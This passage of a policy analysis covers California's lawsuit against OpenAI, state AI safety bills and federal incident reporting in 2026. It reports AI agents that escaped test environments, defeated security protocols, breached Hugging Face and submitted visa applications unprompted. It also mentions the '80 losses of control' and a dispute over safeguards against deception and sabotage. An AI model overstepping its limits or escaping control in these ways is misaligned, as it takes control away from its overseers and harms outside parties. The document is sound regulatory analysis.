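Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered it by testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He pointed to the technical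 and independent reports OpenAI had published and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The financial penalty is hard to predict because it depends on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million customers who had relied on a misleading promise, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models, which could matter more than either penalty. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging.

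The case complicates the distinction between discretion and lack of authority. The emergency office concluded that it had no reportable incident, but Bonta thinks the same conduct broke two broader laws. Under a law against "unfair" practices, nobody knows for certain whether conduct is illegal until a judge decides. If Bonta wins, the conduct will have been a violation all along, but if he loses, at least part of the harm may have been lawful.

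Other officials acted even earlier. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama announced a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

In November, four nonprofits also turned to California's general law, suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites the Australian Medicare breach and the false tip to Philadelphia police as well as the Hugging Face intrusion. Since 2004, private parties, unlike Bonta, have had to show that they lost money or property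 because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that staff time an organization spends responding to a threat can count, but the nonprofits will still have to prove a loss of their own. A harm spread thinly over millions of people may give no single group a large enough loss to sue on, so a suit would depend on an attorney general choosing to bring one.

### Requests to widen California's reporting law

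On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law, although Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier.

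OpenAI's request may have been partly self-interested. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors if the rules eventually applied to them, but also that the protections might be necessary. That seems right, though the competitive advantage would be small for now because SB 53's penalties and many of its duties apply only to large developers.

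A bigger limitation is that the wording OpenAI proposes closely fits OpenAI's own accident. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the Medicare breach, but not the false police tip or a chatbot that gives its users bad advice.

State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. He may be right. The bill would have required developers to report incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways its user had not requested, but only if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that increase, just as lawyers can dispute whether the intrusion "materially increased" risk under SB 53. SB 1047 differed more clearly from SB 53 in requiring audits and a way to shut models down.

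On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The recitals in his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mention AI agents working to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revives parts of a bill he had vetoed.

The state's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations two months later, after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts. It recommended wider incident reporting, baseline standards set by the state, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also proposed giving the state power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and to limit AI systems' use in designing their own successors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even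 stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) links these proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The best-known evidence about AI risks in 2026, including the evidence behind this reversal, came from Hugging Face's own disclosure, the developers' voluntary reports and the press, not from the reporting law, SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law is supposed to generate such evidence so that legislators can write better rules later. The law may still have helped by giving legislators something specific to fix, because it is much easier to see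 that a threshold is too high when a famous case falls below it.

### The December bills

California legislators introduced several AI bills on December 7, the first day of their new session. Bonta is co-sponsoring the two that are especially relevant, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis by a blogger who supports both bills.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53, wrote AB 1, the ASSURE Act. The bill would rewrite SB 53 and lower its threshold for covered models from 10^26 to 10^25 computing operations, matching the EU's. It would also place independent evaluators inside developers and strengthen enforcement. Two of its sections deal with critical safety incidents. State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and development and require monthly reports.

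Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to pass in a similar form, although it still has technical problems, and thinks SB 27 is more aggressive. White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislature doesn't begin work in earnest until January 4, so neither bill has changed what a developer must report.

Congress could also block some of this. A bipartisan draft of a federal AI law would stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Nobody has formally introduced it yet. If it passed as drafted, states would have much less room to respond to a harmful incident with a new rule and would have to rely more on general laws.

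### The federal reporting process

The White House acted after a much less harmful event. On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The new White House AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents, as Hoefer describes.

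The next day, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Their term "control incident" covers cases where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and that weakens its operator's restrictions on it. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't tamper with, and work out the cause before restarting a system.

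This definition is much wider than any state definition. By this standard, OpenAI would have had a control incident by July 5, when its staff found that agents had compromised an internal service. But the guidance is voluntary. Although the task force used the word "must", the United States has no comprehensive AI law, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused to comply. Developers also have a reason to keep voluntary reports vague because, as Hoefer notes, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against them.

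### An alleged violation without a reported harm

In February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion, an AI watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own safety rules when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group did not allege that the model had harmed anyone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that doesn't follow its framework can be in violation even if nobody is hurt.

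The dispute is over the wording of OpenAI's framework, which called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage when a model was rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had given the model that rating. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied.

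Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that he didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this kind of independence, since an earlier and weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing long tasks. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence. Even if the text was unclear, the company could have clarified it before the release instead of afterward.

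Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the release is publicly known. The November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies, but it centers on how the company tested its models, and its two stated grounds are the general laws.

An alleged violation of the AI law led to no visible response, while an event outside that law's reporting duty led to a lawsuit within four months. Bonta had clear authority over the February allegation. He may have used his discretion not to pursue it, decided that OpenAI's reading was correct, or investigated in private, and outsiders can't tell which. One pair of cases is also weak evidence of his priorities, particularly since the law was only about five weeks old in February. But the contrast is what one would expect if enforcers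 pay more attention to harm, or at least to frightening events, than to a disputed breach of a document.

### How much depended on a dramatic event

The table lists the main responses of 2026 and what prompted each.

| Response | What prompted it | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | Hugging Face intrusion | Filed; no ruling |
| OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 | Hugging Face intrusion | Partly overtaken by AB 1 |
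| Governor's review | Publicized incidents of agents defeating safeguards | Recommendations published |
| AB 1 and SB 27 | The review, and fears about AI that improves itself | Introduced |
| Federal reporting process | Anthropic's disclosures, including the visa forms | Voluntary guidance; process in design |
| Midas Project's allegation | A disputed reading of a safety framework | No known action |

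Every response except the last followed an event that a newspaper could explain in a sentence. The events had to be public, but they did not have to do much damage. The visa applications harmed almost nobody, but a machine filling in government forms without permission is easy to picture, and the government itself received the forms. If OpenAI's agents had broken out of the test but stopped before reaching another company, Hugging Face would have had nothing to announce, and OpenAI might have had much less reason to search its old records.

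Once officials were interested, they also learned about less dramatic events. Bonta heard about the 80 losses of control because he was already investigating one of them. This is probably the best thing about a public scandal, but the other events that come to light are mostly of the same kind. An investigation of escaping agents is unlikely to reveal that a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly in a way that no law forbids.

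News coverage strongly favors sudden harms. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters and the American government's response to them. A food shortage had to kill almost 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television news. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with a competing news event such as the Olympics, which suggests that coverage influenced the decision. The main public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press reports, so they probably share this bias.

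General laws can deal with slow harms, but not quickly or reliably. Santa Clara County sued lead-paint manufacturers in 2000 over paint sold for use in homes when it was still legal. Other California governments joined the case, which relied on public nuisance, as Bonta does now. The governments won $1.15 billion at trial, an appeals court narrowed the award, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. California also sued six carmakers in 2006 over their contribution to climate change, but a federal judge dismissed that nuisance claim the following year because he thought it raised questions for the political branches. The state lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on users may test the same approach for AI, though several of the harms they describe are deaths, which are sudden and easy to notice.

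Routine data are a better way to find slow harms. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission could count baby-walker injuries without a famous accident because it collects records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments. A voluntary standard came first, and in 2010 the agency made a stricter one mandatory. *Infant Walker-Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims et al., 2018) found that injuries averaged 22.7% lower in the four years after the mandatory standard than in the four years before. Injuries were already falling, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

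The same approach could work for the hypothetical chatbot whose bad advice raised hospital admissions from 100 to 150 per 100,000 people. No journalist would see anything unusual, but a million users would have about 1,500 admissions, compared with 1,000 among a million similar people who didn't use it. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 100, so a difference of 500 would be obvious.

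To find this harm, someone would have to know which patients had used the chatbot and check that they weren't simply sicker to begin with. Hospitals don't routinely ask about chatbot use, and the developer has the conversations but not the medical records. The most prominent December bills wouldn't connect the conversations to the records, because they focus on catastrophic risk. Other bills in the same package cover workers and consumer data, which is closer to the problem. Even the Toxics Release Inventory, which counts lawful pollution every year whether or not there is an accident, was created because of the Bhopal disaster.
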